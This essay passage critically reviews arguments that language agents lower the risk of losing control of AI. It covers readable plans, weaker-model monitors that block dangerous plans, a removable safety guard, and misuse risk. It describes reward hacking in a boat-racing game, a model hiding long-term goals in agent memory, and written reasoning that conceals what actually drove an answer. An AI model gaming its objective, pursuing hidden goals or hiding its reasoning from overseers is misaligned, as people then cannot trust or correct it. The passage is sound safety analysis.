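*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, makes a much broader argument for agents that work in ordinary language. Their main example is a simulated town whose characters keep memories and goals as written sentences and use a language model to plan each day. These characters don't predict the result of each possible action, so the argument concerns readable plans in general, whereas an agent with a simulator also produces readable predictions.

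Part of the argument is that people can give such an agent its goal in words. In an older experiment, researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent told to win the race would have no reason to do this, because the language model understands what the instruction means.

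WebDreamer receives its goal in words, but it chooses the action that its evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator gives the highest score to a page that only looks like success, the agent will choose the action that seems to lead there. Search can therefore bring back some of the problem that a written goal was meant to solve.

The other main part of the argument is that people can read an agent's plans and stop a dangerous one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an older, less capable model could grade each plan for danger and block the agent if it judges the plan too dangerous. SafePred is similar, but its guard checks individual actions for everyday risks rather than looking for plans to seize power.

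They also estimate how much language agents might reduce the chance of a catastrophe in which people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They start from four probabilities by Joseph Carlsmith. These are the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that this permanently disempowers humanity, and that the result counts as an existential catastrophe. Each is conditional on the ones before it, so the total is their product:

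0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10.

In one example, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third numbers by ten and halve the second, which reduces the total from 10% to about 0.05%. Smaller reductions give about 1.9%. They themselves think the risk falls by roughly a factor of ten. All these figures are judgements, and no experiment has measured the reductions.

One objection is that the underlying language model might secretly pursue goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent or how that agent works. But WebDreamer's prompts tell the model that it is navigating a browser, and the evaluator's prompt explains that a world model predicted the page changes. Their other reply is stronger. The model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so the model could carry out a long-term plan only by storing information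 in the agent's memory. People could read that memory, but they would still have to recognise the plan.

Another objection is that written reasoning can hide the real cause of an answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which hints in the prompt influenced the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but the models' explanations never mentioned the hints. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and that they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reply is weak for web agents, whose prompts contain text from pages that anyone may have written. Commenting on their paper on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, a reader raised a related question about attacks on the underlying model and noted that earlier proposals for preventing them had significant drawbacks.

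### Better planning for harmful tasks

A readable and obedient agent may also be more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. The philosopher Yum argued in 2024 that work to align AI with its users' goals probably makes the world less safe overall because it increases the risk of misuse. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns, but replies that the original paper claimed only that language agents lower the risk of losing control of AI. This defends the paper's claim but does not show that language agents reduce the total risk.

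The same conflict appears in the paper on Language Agent Tree Search. Zhou and colleagues write that better autonomous decision-making may make harmful uses easier, and that more capable agents could create security risks such as running malware. They also claim that their method makes agents easier to interpret and potentially easier to align, because the agents reason and reflect in language. They did not test whether the method increases harmful ability or makes agents easier to interpret.

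Simulation would help an agent with a harmful task in the same way as with a harmless one. WebDreamer's evaluator scores progress towards whatever the user requests, and its prompt doesn't tell it to check whether the request is acceptable. The language model may refuse, but the search adds no protection. Simulating attempts could also reduce failed actions on a real site that might alert its owner. The gain may be small, since simulation often adds little to success on ordinary tasks, but neither Gu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues measured the gain on harmful ones.

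SafePred doesn't address this risk. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent isn't malicious, and they tested SafePred against planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes, not harmful requests from users. The guard is also part of the scaffold, so anyone who runs their own copy of the agent can remove it.
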